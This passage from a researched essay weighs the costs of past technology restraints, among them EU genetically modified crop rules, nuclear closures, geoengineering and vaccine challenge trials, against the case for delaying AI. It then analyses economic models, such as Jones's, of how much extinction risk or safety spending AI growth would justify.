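Europe's rules probably did more harm abroad than at home. Hansen and Wingender estimate that without any bans on cultivation, the world's farmers would have produced $69 billion more in 2019, including 28 percent more maize. Sub-Saharan Africa lost the most because it is warm, its farmers can afford few pesticides, and it grows a lot of maize and cotton. In a country where field crops make up 10 percent of the economy, a 15 percent larger harvest would be worth about 1.5 percent of GDP, over two hundred times the share of GDP that European farming lost.

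The $69 billion estimate is probably too high. It values the additional crops at existing prices, but maize would be cheaper if there were 28 percent more of it. It also assumes that GM seed would do as well in new countries as in similar ones that already use it. Burkina Faso adopted insect-resistant cotton in 2008 and began to abandon it about seven years later, because the fibres were too short to sell for a good price.

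Governments that depended on European customers had a strong reason to be careful about GM crops, though Europe did not cause every ban. Mexico allowed GM soybeans in 2012 but immediately withdrew permission because beekeepers feared they could no longer sell honey to the EU. Many African countries ban GM crops partly to protect their exports to Europe, and some have copied Europe's way of regulating them, according to *Processes for regulating genetically modified and gene edited plants*.

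For most of these countries, the caution wasn't worth it. The economist Kym Anderson found that if Asian and African countries banned imports of GM crops, their people would lose far more than the countries would gain from easier access to European markets, according to Biofortified's *Developing countries would not gain if they imposed bans* (2010). Even if Europe's influence accounts for only a tenth of the $69 billion, the damage abroad is more than five times Park and colleagues' highest estimate for European farmers. Restrictions on AI in a large market could spread in the same way to countries with fewer doctors and teachers, which might gain more from the technology.

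The best-known example of harm to poor countries is the delay in approving Golden Rice, which European scientists modified to contain beta-carotene. The body turns beta-carotene into vitamin A, and a lack of vitamin A blinds and kills many children in these countries. In 2014 the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that India had lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life to the delay in the decade from 2002. They valued the loss at at least $199 million a year, or about $1,400 for each healthy year lost, which was roughly the average Indian's annual income at the time.

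That estimate assumes that farmers could have started planting the rice in 2002. The first version contained so little beta-carotene that scientists had to develop a better one, which they announced in 2005. Breeders then spent years trying to get the trait into varieties that yielded as well as ordinary rice. Regulation slowed this work by making field trials harder, but part of the delay would have happened anyway. The Philippines approved Golden Rice for cultivation in 2021, but a court there revoked the permit in 2024. European campaigners have long opposed the rice, but Asian governments and courts decided whether farmers could grow it.

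### What Europeans got in return

Many Europeans don't want to eat GM food, and economists count satisfying that preference as a benefit even if the food is safe. Park and colleagues' estimate of the policy's cost to European farmers comes to between €1 and €2 a year for each person then living in the EU. If the average person would have paid that much to keep GM crops out of the fields, the policy was worth that cost.

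Labels alone could have satisfied much of this demand, since shoppers can avoid GM food without a ban on growing it. A ban has an added benefit only if people object to GM crops being grown nearby, or if pollen and shared machinery make it expensive to keep GM and non-GM crops apart. Some buyers pay more for GM-free produce, including feed, but that premium isn't all gain, because part of it covers separate storage, transport and testing.

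Opponents of GM crops also argue that the law wasn't the main obstacle. According to GMWatch's *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation*, consumers and the market opposed the crops, so almost nobody grew them. If so, the restrictions cost little, because lifting them would have changed little. The argument is plausible for crops that people eat directly, since many supermarkets refused to stock GM food, but less convincing for animal feed, which Europe already imports in GM form. Romanian farmers readily grew GM soybeans until they had to stop, and Spanish farmers still choose GM maize.

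Europe also avoided some problems that appeared later in the Americas. Many farmers there relied on glyphosate alone, and by May 2026, 62 weed species had become resistant to it. Farmers now often use several herbicides and pay more for seed that tolerates them, so weed control on GM crops costs more than it did in the early 2000s. Brookes points out that weeds also resist the herbicides farmers use on ordinary crops, and that farmers would have gone back to ordinary seed if GM seed had stopped being profitable. But his estimates of farmers' gains don't include any harm herbicides do beyond the farm.

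GM crops would probably have reduced pesticide use only modestly in Europe. In a companion paper, Brookes (2026) calculates that they have reduced the weight of pesticides used on the crops concerned by 6.5 percent since 1996. About half of that reduction came from insect-resistant cotton, and almost all of the EU's cotton grows in Greece and Spain.

Another worry is that GM crops give a few seed companies too much power, because the companies can patent the plants. In rich countries, seed suppliers have received 29 percent of the total gains from GM technology and farmers have kept the rest. Europe's rules may have concentrated that power further, since small breeders can't afford years of safety studies for a crop that governments may then refuse.

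### A new law for edited plants

Since 2012, scientists have been able to use a tool called CRISPR to change a plant's own genes at a chosen point, often without adding DNA from another species. EU law calls this and similar methods new genomic techniques (NGTs). In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that plants made with new forms of mutagenesis, which alter existing genes, fell under the same rules as older GM crops.

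The EU has now relaxed those rules for many edited plants. Its new regulation, which the European Parliament approved on 17 June 2026, divides these plants into two categories (European Parliament, *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed*, 2026). Category 1 covers plants with a limited number of changes that could also have come from conventional breeding. Once regulators have confirmed this, companies can sell them much like ordinary plants. Seed bags must carry a label, but food doesn't need one. All other edited plants are in category 2 and still need a risk assessment, authorisation and a label, and member states can ban their cultivation. Organic farmers may not use either kind.

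A plant can't qualify for category 1 if the edit makes it tolerate a herbicide or produce a known insecticide. Those two traits account for 99.8 percent of the income that Brookes credits to GM crops so far. The law also leaves older GM crops under the old rules, so it recovers almost none of the income that Park and colleagues said European farmers were losing. The law could recover some of the losses that nobody measured. Products already on sale or in development elsewhere include low-gluten wheat, drought-tolerant maize and disease-resistant potatoes, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* (2026). Edited farm animals and microbes still have no similar route to market, as Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026) note in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*.

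Supporters of the law talked more about competition and food security than about the safety of old GM crops. The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) lists reducing farmers' dependence on imports among the law's main aims. Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament* reports that Copa and Cogeca, which represent European farmers and their co-operatives, called the vote a "landmark decision." GMWatch's *Review 606* instead attributes the result to an industry that has gained influence since Brexit and the rise of the far right.

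Both accounts leave out how much the supporters conceded. Parliament itself had asked for herbicide-tolerant and insecticidal plants to be excluded from category 1, according to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*. These crops had caused most of the earlier controversy. If European politicians had become more favourable to GM crops in general, they would probably have relaxed the old rules too.

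Opponents lost on labels and patents. In 2024 Parliament wanted labels on all NGT products and an end to patents on seed, but the final law included neither. ARCHE NOAH, an Austrian group that campaigns for seed diversity, criticizes both omissions in *Neue Gentechnik* (2026) and expects large companies to gain even more control over seed. The law does require developers to declare their patents, and it sets up a voluntary code on fair licensing.

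According to the European Commission, the regulation came into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028. The Commission still has to write the detailed rules for classifying plants. GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* reports that Slovakia has asked the Court of Justice to strike the law down, and that a German organic breeding association and others have brought a separate case. ARGE Gentechnik-frei (2026), which represents Austria's GM-free food industry, wants Austria to support Slovakia, arguing that companies can't easily keep their products GM-free if most edited ingredients arrive without a label. Even if the law survives, European farmers will have waited ten years from the 2018 ruling for the simpler rules to apply.

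## Why did societies accept these losses, and do the same reasons apply to AI?

Governments held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and GM crops for decades, and most voters either supported the restrictions or put up with them. If voters' reasons also apply to AI, people might accept the much larger loss from restraining it.

### Technologies that people turned down

In its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, the research group AI Impacts has looked for cases in which someone could have gained a lot from a technology but held back out of concern for other people. Its researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then picked promising ones to study. They have investigated nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials for vaccines.

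Geoengineering here means spraying fine particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the Earth. In a challenge trial, researchers vaccinate volunteers and then deliberately infect them, instead of waiting for enough of them to catch the disease. Nobody ran a challenge trial of a COVID-19 vaccine until regulators had approved several vaccines based on ordinary trials.

The table's estimates come from AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* and are accurate only to within a factor of ten. The last column leaves out the value of the lives.

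| Technology | Who held back | Value given up | Share of one year's world GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | Large countries and global organisations | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | 0.9–9% each year (of 2025 GDP) |
| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | 0.001–0.01% each year |
| Challenge trials for COVID-19 vaccines | Drug companies and ethics boards | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives | 1–12% once |

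The dollar figure for challenge trials looks too high. World output in 2020 was about $7 trillion a month, roughly 6 percent below pre-pandemic forecasts, so ending the slump a month early would have been worth about $0.4 trillion. To gain even $1 trillion, the trials would have had to speed up vaccine approval by more than two months, and the economy would have had to recover immediately after approval.

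The number of lives saved is easier to believe. The Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites an estimate that challenge trials would have brought approval forward by one to eight months and saved between 720,000 and 5.76 million years of life. If each person who died lost about ten years of life, the trials would have prevented 72,000 to 576,000 deaths. The number would be lower if factories couldn't have produced the doses any sooner.

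The figure for geoengineering assumes that the particles would prevent most of the damage from climate change and do little harm themselves. In September 2025, more than 40 experts warned that the method was extremely unlikely to work and could disrupt weather patterns (Kaufman, 2025, *Who's Ready to Think About Blocking Out the Sun?*). If they are right, the world has lost little by not using the method.

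### Were the technologies worth having?

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has compiled a longer list, which had about 160 candidate cases when Maas described it in an online comment. Many still needed investigation. *Paths Untaken* (Maas, 2022) gives examples such as nuclear-powered aircraft and a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima that never got past the design stage. Between 31 and 38 countries considered or started nuclear weapons programmes, and most gave up.

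One objection is that people abandoned many of these technologies because they didn't pay. Morrison (2025) describes a 122-year "pause" in London's electric cabs, but also reports that the original cabs cost too much, broke down often and were slower than horses. Short battery range is a simpler explanation for the decline of early electric cars in America than the one Maas gives, which is that buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring. The American supersonic airliner is also a doubtful precedent, because it would probably have lost money.

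Maas replies that people also make the opposite mistake, remembering the weapons governments built and forgetting the ones they turned down. Once a project has been abandoned, it's easy to assume it could never have worked. This is plausible, but nobody can count the forgotten cases.

The lists also leave out technologies that people feared but developed anyway, such as in vitro fertilisation. One good example of restraint is enough to disprove the claim that every valuable technology gets built, but to estimate how often restraint succeeds, researchers would need a list of all the technologies that people seriously tried to stop, including those they failed to stop.

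### Gains that nobody could sell

AI Impacts' main doubt about its own cases is that no single actor could have captured most of the value. Rick Korzekwa's summary for AI Impacts, *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, says it isn't clear "whether the temptation was closer to $10B or $1T."

People who live near a coal plant would breathe cleaner air if a reactor replaced it, but the reactor's owner can't charge them for that. An earlier COVID-19 vaccine would have saved many lives, but Pfizer might not have earned much more from it. Park and colleagues' estimate of what GM crops would have earned European farmers comes to only €37 to €77 a year for each of the EU's roughly 12 million farms. This explanation doesn't fit supersonic airliners, because their makers could have charged passengers for the time saved.

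AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation: Geoengineering* (2023) estimates that a large country would gain around $10 billion a year from geoengineering. A coastal city could protect itself as cheaply by building levees, and an oil company would gain little. The estimate for large countries looks low. A country with a fifth of world output might expect a fifth of the benefit, or at least $200 billion a year by mid-century, but AI Impacts based its figure on what governments say they gain from their current climate policies. The temptation to use geoengineering could therefore become much stronger as the climate warms.

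This explanation fails for AI because companies can charge for a better model as soon as they release it. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were already bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year. Customers would still receive much of the benefit, but the companies' share is more than enough to make them want to continue.

### Who gets the blame?

When a regulator approves a product that kills people, everyone knows whom to blame, but the people a blocked product would have saved usually never find out. AI Impacts thinks this helps explain how agencies can block technologies worth many billions of dollars.

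Medicine provides the best evidence. An American ethics board can expect blame if a volunteer dies in a challenge trial, but not if a pandemic lasts a month longer. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) gives the example of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills 500,000 people a year worldwide. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. Challenge trials are becoming more common, but researchers start only about 30 a year, or 2 percent of all infectious disease trials, according to PharmaVoice.

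Unequal blame may also have encouraged American nuclear regulators to keep adding safety rules, since they got no credit for cheap electricity. Unequal blame explains less about Italy, where voters rejected nuclear power themselves, or about the supersonic airliner, which Congress cancelled.

Whether the same reasons apply to AI depends on whether a restraint takes away something people already have. On 12 June 2026, the US government told Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented. Anthropic disabled the models for everyone (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). The government lifted the restriction about three weeks later, according to DW. Complaints may not have been the reason, but Anthropic's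 customers knew immediately what they had lost, unlike the people a delayed vaccine would have saved.

The losses from a pause on training stronger models would be less visible, because nobody can name a patient whom an untrained model would have helped cure. But opponents of restraint already talk about lost benefits in general. *The Selfish Moratorium* cites a 2025 American Enterprise Institute argument that a moratorium would slow innovation, give bureaucrats more power and greatly help China. Officials who restrained AI would therefore face more criticism for lost benefits than an ethics board does. The United States also has no regulator that must approve each new AI model the way the FDA must approve each new drug.

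### When defiance costs too much

Pfizer could have broken the rules and infected volunteers with COVID-19 early in the pandemic. AI Impacts expects that the company would have lost its standing among doctors and might not have survived.

Disapproval held back geoengineering even earlier, at the research stage. Scientists published only one or two papers a year on the subject before 2006, when Paul Crutzen, who had shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland for work on ozone, broke the taboo. By 2009 they were publishing more than 50 a year. But according to AI Impacts, scientists tried twice between 2010 and March 2023 to test the particles outdoors, and neither experiment had gone ahead. Kaufman finds that scientists' resistance has begun to soften as climate forecasts get worse, so a norm can weaken when people expect to lose more by holding back.

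Human cloning is another example. Karpf recounts in *The myth of technological inevitability* that the physicist G. Richard Seed declared "Cloning is inevitable," and that a magazine cover in February 2001 predicted someone would clone a human within a year. According to The Guardian, nobody had done so by July 2025, and the only scientist to have genetically engineered humans had gone to prison. But few companies stood to make much money from cloning people, so the norm against it didn't have to overcome a strong commercial interest.

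Norms also vary by country. Building a reactor is far more acceptable in France than in Italy, and many European supermarkets refused to sell GM food that American shops stocked.

It would be hard to make AI taboo when more than a billion people use it and many researchers have built careers on it. A narrower norm against training dangerous models is more realistic, but violations would be hard to spot. People notice when someone builds a reactor, but a data centre training a dangerous model might look like one updating a search engine.

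Opposition could still grow from local disputes. The American and German movements against nuclear power began with protests against single plants, at Bodega Bay in California and Wyhl in Germany, as AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation: Nuclear Power* (2023) describes. Residents near proposed data centres now object to their noise and their use of water and electricity, according to The Capitol Forum's *Nuclear Won't Save the AI Buildout*. But a company can answer those complaints by building somewhere else or paying for its own power supply, and neither makes the models safer.

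### What people could use instead

The availability of adequate alternatives helps explain more of the cases than thin gains, unequal blame or social norms do. Germany replaced most of its lost nuclear power with coal power and imports. Travellers took ordinary jets, and European farmers planted ordinary seed and bought GM feed from abroad. Ordinary trials produced several COVID-19 vaccines within about a year. Geoengineering is a partial exception, because cutting emissions could also limit warming but would cost far more.

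An alternative can be good enough for most people and still do a lot of harm. After Germany and Japan closed nuclear reactors, coal smoke killed people in Germany and expensive heating contributed to deaths in Japan. But the electricity stayed on, so most voters had no reason to connect those deaths with the closures.

A pause on AI could also leave people with a good alternative. *The Closing Window* (2026) discusses a proposed agreement that would restrict the training of more powerful models but let people keep using existing ones. Someone who relies on a chatbot to write letters or computer code would lose nothing at first, which makes a pause easier to accept than a ban on AI. The alternative improves with every new model companies release before the pause begins. But if one of those models is catastrophically dangerous, governments would have to monitor how people use it as well, so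 waiting too long could leave users worse off.

Governments may not regard existing models as good enough. Security researcher Muhammad Amir's *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* (Australian Institute of International Affairs) argues that states increasingly associate AI with survival and military advantage. An older model is a poor substitute if a rival's army has a better one. Many countries that gave up nuclear weapons programmes could rely on a powerful ally for protection, but the United States and China have no stronger ally.

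### How many failures can a restraint survive?

Italy's ban on nuclear power worked even though France kept its reactors. An accident in France could still spread radiation across the border, but Italians no longer had to worry about an accident at an Italian plant. The danger depends roughly on the number of reactors, so each country that gives them up reduces it.

A single AI system might be enough to endanger the whole world. Suppose ten countries agree to a ban, and each independently has a 95 percent chance of keeping to it. A ban on reactors would remove 95 percent of the danger on average, assuming each country has the same number, but a ban on an AI system that could cause a global catastrophe would leave about a 40 percent chance that at least one country builds it.

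The number of possible violators would also grow. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year as methods improve. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $4 million in five years, even if chips got no cheaper. The proposal therefore calls for worldwide enforcement and conservative limits on AI development.

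AI Impacts warns that restraining AI as successfully as nuclear power would not be enough if one AI system could threaten everyone. It also accepts that the risk might instead grow with the number of systems. If the main danger is that criminals will misuse widely available models, a ban that only some countries adopt could still help.

Geoengineering is the closest precedent for a danger that one actor could create alone. A country could alter the world's climate for $1 billion to $10 billion a year, and none has done so. But a country that tried would have to keep spraying particles into the air for years, which would give other governments time to notice and object. They might not have time to stop an AI system that had already escaped control.

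### Two readings of the record

Grace concludes from a list of delayed technologies that the economic forces behind them are "feebler than commonly thought." In *Human level AI is not inevitable*, the journalist Garrison Lovely likewise argues that people choose which technologies to develop. The evidence supports them at least in part, since Germany closed working reactors that were worth keeping, and European governments stopped farmers from planting crops that would have saved them money.

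The less hopeful reading is that nobody has ever restrained anything as large or as profitable as AI. Even Barnett and Scher (2025), who want a worldwide halt, acknowledge in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that technologies restrained in the past often had modest short-term benefits, whereas AI is likely to be extremely useful before progress must stop. Maas notes that restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop and earned nothing along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. These conditions are weak or absent for AI.

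The two readings are compatible. The cases show that valuable technologies can be stopped, but they give little reason to expect that restraint would succeed against an industry with as much to lose as AI's. Geoengineering and challenge trials are the only cases in which the estimated losses approach what a long restraint on AI might cost. In both, the estimates are shaky, and no company could have sold most of the benefit.

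Whether the cost of restraining AI would fall outside past experience, and by how much, depends on the restraint and on how useful AI turns out to be. Under Acemoglu's forecast, a one-year delay would cost a smaller share of output each year than Germany's nuclear closures did. If a permanent cap prevented a decade of 5 percent growth, output would end up a quarter lower than it would otherwise have been. No society in these lists has knowingly accepted a loss of that size.

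## How much risk would justify giving up the growth?

Whether it is worth giving up a quarter of future output depends on how likely extinction would otherwise be. The Stanford economist Charles Jones has written two papers on this tradeoff. In one, Jones works out how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth, and in the other, how much they should spend to reduce that risk. Jones joined Anthropic in mid-2026, after writing both.

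### Ten percent growth against a chance of extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that AI would raise consumption by 10 percent a year but would also have a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. In the model, society can use AI for as long as it likes and then turn it off.

At $10 million a life, each year that a typical 40-year-old American has left is worth about $250,000, or about six times the $40,000 that the average American consumes in a year. Another year of AI adds 10 percent to consumption but brings a 1 percent chance of losing something worth six times consumption, an expected loss of 6 percent. The gain is larger, so society should continue using AI. If the annual risk were 2 percent, the expected loss would be 12 percent and society should never turn AI on.

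As people get richer, each extra dollar matters less to them, so life becomes worth more relative to consumption. When a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, the expected loss from the risk equals the gain from growth, and society should give up the growth.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Jones uses a standard utility function, a formula that converts consumption into wellbeing: u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ). Here c is consumption, γ (gamma) sets how quickly extra consumption loses value, and ū is a constant chosen to make a year of life worth six times today's consumption. When γ is 1, a logarithm replaces the fraction. If today's consumption counts as 1 and death as 0, the function becomes:

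- **γ = 1 (logarithmic): 6 + ln c.** Every doubling of consumption adds the same 0.69, without limit.
- **γ = 2: 7 − 1/c.** The first doubling raises wellbeing from 6 to 6.5 and the second to 6.75, but it can never pass 7.
- **γ = 3: 6.5 − 1/(2c²).** Wellbeing can never pass 6.5.

With logarithmic utility, society should use AI for 40 years. Consumption would be 55 times higher, and the chance of extinction over that time would be about one in three. With γ at 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when it is 57 percent richer and has taken a 4 percent risk. With γ at 3, it should stop after 2.4 years, having taken a 2 percent risk.

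This version assumes there is no growth without AI. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds ordinary growth of 2 percent a year and finds that society should then use AI for less time, in one case for 15 years instead of 37.

Jones's second model also includes ordinary growth. Society chooses once between AI and no AI, and everyone faces the whole risk immediately. The table shows the highest risk worth taking.

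| How fast extra consumption loses value | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Even infinite consumption justifies little risk when γ is 2. It would raise wellbeing from 6 to 7, so nobody should accept more than a one-in-seven chance of death for it. Ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to 7 anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to about 7 percent.

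Economists disagree on γ. Jones rejects logarithmic utility (γ = 1) for extreme cases because it would justify almost any gamble for infinite consumption. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) also finds very little tolerance of extinction risk when γ is above 1. But at a γ of 1.5, a central estimate in macroeconomics, Jones's second model gives an acceptable risk of about 10 percent for 10 percent growth, twice the figure at a γ of 2.

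### If AI also made people live longer

The strongest argument in Jones's work for taking a large risk is in the last column of the table. If AI halved the death rate from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, average life expectancy in the model would double from 100 years to 200. The acceptable risk would then rise above 25 percent, no matter how little people valued extra consumption.

Most of that 25 percent comes from the longer lives. Jones discounts the future by 1 percent a year. Adding a 1 percent death rate brings the total to 2 percent, so a lifetime is worth 50 years of present wellbeing (1 divided by 0.02). With a death rate of 0.5 percent, a lifetime is worth 67 years. Someone offered 67 years instead of 50 could accept a 25 percent chance of getting nothing and be no worse off on average. Extra years don't lose value the way extra consumption does, because each one brings a full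 year of wellbeing.

It is optimistic to expect AI to halve the death rate. The model also compares having AI now with never having it. A society that delayed AI could still get the longer lives later, though some people would die before then.

The result also depends on how we count future people. Caring more about the future lowers the acceptable risk towards zero if lives don't get longer, since extinction would destroy more, but the acceptable risk can pass 90 percent if they do. This is partly because longer lives mean more people alive at once. If the same number of babies are born each year and everyone lives twice as long, the population doubles, and someone who cares only about the total number of life-years would accept a 50 percent chance of extinction for that. Jones notes that many people see a risk of extinction as worse than other risks that would kill as many people on average,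 which would make them more cautious.

### How much to spend on making AI safer

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that companies will develop AI and works out what share of income, s, people should spend on reducing the danger:

s / (1 − s) = elasticity × risk × value of life

The elasticity is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. In a cautious example, Jones assumes an elasticity of 0.01 and a 1 percent risk of extinction. A life worth $10 million is about 180 times the $56,000 the average American consumed in 2023. Multiplying the elasticity, the risk and this ratio (0.01 × 1% × 180) gives 1.8 percent of income.

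The fuller model assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction after ten years if nobody spends anything to prevent it. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. Jones calculates that people should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the ten years, which would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. The calculation considers only these people's own interests and puts no value on future generations.

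Jones then ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions, including risks from 0 to 2 percent. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1 percent of GDP a year. It was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in a third. Spending nothing is best when the risk is tiny or when money does little to reduce it, because even the first dollar then buys less than a dollar's worth of safety.

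The 15.8 percent figure is too high for the assumptions behind it. At $10 million a life, removing the whole avoidable risk of 0.5 percent would be worth $50,000 per person, or about 60 percent of a year's GDP per person. Yet people in the model would spend more than one and a half years' GDP per person to remove two-thirds of that risk. The error appears to come from mixing units. Jones measures spending as a share of ten years' income but sets the value of a life at 180, which is its value in years of consumption. Its value in decades of consumption is 18.

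With the same units on both sides, the best amount to spend in the baseline case is zero, because spending a year's GDP would remove only half of a danger worth 60 percent of a year's GDP. The correction has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten, so 15.8 percent would be right for a 10 percent risk and about 8 percent for a 5 percent risk. The simulations mix units in the same way, so their average is also too high. The 1.8 percent in the simple example makes sense as a single payment, but not as an annual payment for a decade.

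Jones's conclusion can still hold for people who think the danger is greater. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Anyone who accepts those estimates, and Jones's assumptions about what money can achieve, should support spending 8 to 16 percent of GDP a year, which would be too much for someone who puts the risk at 1 percent.

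Jones also compares AI with Covid-19. The disease had a death rate of roughly 0.3 percent, and Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP as they limited their activity to avoid it. Jones argues that a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile if AI is at least as dangerous.

The comparison shows that people will accept a large loss to avoid a risk of death below 1 percent. But Jones acknowledges that the pandemic was short and that nobody knows whether 4 percent was the right amount. People could also see the hospitals filling up, and staying at home had a fairly direct effect on infections, whereas nobody knows how much safety a billion dollars of AI research buys.

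### What a year's delay would have to achieve

The growth lost to a delay reduces what people can consume, as spending on safety does, so we can value both in the same way. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. A restraint would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by at least its cost divided by that sum.

| Forecast of growth with AI | Cost to the United States | Fall in risk needed (percentage points) |
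|---|---|---|
| One-year delay, Acemoglu's forecast | $0.2 trillion | 0.006 |
| One-year delay, Aghion and Bunel's forecast | $2.0 trillion | 0.06 |
| One-year delay, 5% growth | $9.5 trillion | 0.3 |
| One-year delay, 10% growth | $32 trillion | 0.9 |
| One-year delay, 15% growth | $65 trillion | 1.9 |
| Permanent cap, 5% growth, over thirty years | $215 trillion | 6.3 |

The required reductions would be smaller if we counted future generations or used the Department of Transportation's higher figure of $14.2 million. They would be larger if AI would also have cured diseases. Jones's second model gives similar results. With γ at 2, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by about 0.2 percentage points, even if AI permanently raised growth to 10 percent. If AI would also halve the death rate, the delay would have to lower the risk by about 0.6 points.

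Whether a delay could achieve this depends on the initial risk. Suppose a year of extra safety research removes a tenth of the risk. A one-year delay would then cut a 10 percent risk by 1 percentage point, enough to justify the delay even if AI would raise growth to 10 percent. If the risk is only 1 percent, the cut is 0.1 percentage points, which isn't enough even at 5 percent growth. The delay may not reduce the risk at all if nobody does any safety research during it, or if a less careful rival catches up.

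The essay on the Effective Altruism Forum tests a six-month pause in a world where AI brings 30 percent growth and a 1 percent annual risk. The pause lowers the risk by a twentieth or a tenth. In most cases it does slightly more harm than good, with losses of up to about 0.4 percent of the value of the future. It helps when extra consumption keeps most of its value and either people discount the future little or the pause cuts the risk by a tenth. In those cases people want to use AI for decades, so a small cut in the annual risk adds up, and the gain can reach 3.3 percent.

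### Waiting to find out

In the models discussed so far, nobody learns anything about the danger by waiting. In practice, years of safe use would be some evidence that AI is safe, and a serious accident would be evidence that it isn't.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models a technology that might turn out to have disastrous uses. Each industry chooses when to adopt it, and if the disaster comes, some can't go back to the old technology. The chance that the technology is disastrous starts at 20 percent, and if it is, the disaster takes twenty years to appear on average. Under these assumptions, the chance falls to about 8 percent after twenty years without a disaster and 3 percent after forty.

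The best policy is to start with the industries where a disaster would do the least damage and add others as confidence grows. In the example, where the old technology grows by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent, full adoption takes about 40 years. If the new technology grows by 3.8 percent, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster growth calls for slower adoption because a more powerful technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Most of its benefits also lie further in the future, so a few years' delay loses a smaller share of them.

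In this example, however, society gives up little by waiting. The new technology starts out no better than the old one, and after ten years even the faster version is only about 20 percent better. The model also can't represent growth of 10 percent, because growth has to stay below the discount rate of 4 percent. The wait of 40 to 60 years is therefore a poor guide for AI if AI soon brings large gains. The model's argument for caution is more useful than its timetable, especially the point that companies adopt new technology too quickly when other people bear part of the damage.

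Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning from use too. Using AI more widely reveals more about it, but the expansion can't be reversed. Waiting is safer but delays the benefits.

Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far a company can scale up a technology in each period. The regulator adjusts the cap as evidence arrives. A company that privately discovers a danger can stay below the cap, and one that is too optimistic can't exceed it. They prove that under this rule society does at least as well as it would if the regulator ran the technology itself with only the information it has. This holds whatever the company has learned and however much more willing it is than society to take risks.

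The proof assumes that a harmful technology also hurts the company, although less than it hurts everyone else. A company that could profit from the harm would have no reason to stay below the cap. The method also needs warning signs, because if the first clear evidence of danger is the catastrophe itself, the regulator will move the cap too late. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where to set the cap, and consider the 2023 call for a pause premature in hindsight.

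### Could slower growth be more dangerous?

These models treat life without AI as safe, but people already face nuclear weapons and the possibility of engineered diseases. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) that faster technological progress can make survival more likely by shortening the time people are exposed to such dangers.

Suppose the world faces a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year until someone develops a technology that removes the danger. If this takes ten years, the total risk is about 10 percent. Faster progress that delivers the technology in five years would cut the total to about 5 percent. Stopping progress would leave the annual risk in place forever, and a catastrophe would eventually become almost certain.

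Growth can also lead people to spend more on safety, for the same reason that richer people accept less risk in Jones's model. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the annual risk of catastrophe is now about 0.1 percent, and it rises for a while before falling as people become rich enough to pay for protection. Humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely in the simulation is 65 percent, and jumping ahead by ten years of ordinary progress would raise it by about 0.7 percentage points.

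The result depends on progress speeding up in every field at once. If dangerous technologies advance faster but safety measures don't, acceleration can reduce the chance of survival to zero. Restraining AI alone wouldn't stop progress in vaccines or arms control, so the model doesn't show that doing so is dangerous. It does suggest a drawback if AI is needed to develop those protections.

Developing a technology can be dangerous in itself, like drawing a ball from an urn that may contain a fatal one. Developing the same technologies sooner doesn't change the total risk unless running several experiments at once is more dangerous than running them one after another. In that case, faster progress makes a catastrophe more likely. In a newer version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) still conclude that the safest growth rate is usually above zero and may easily be high. 2PM's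 *Strategy* (2026) quotes the paper's explanation that these concurrent dangers can put an upper limit on that rate.

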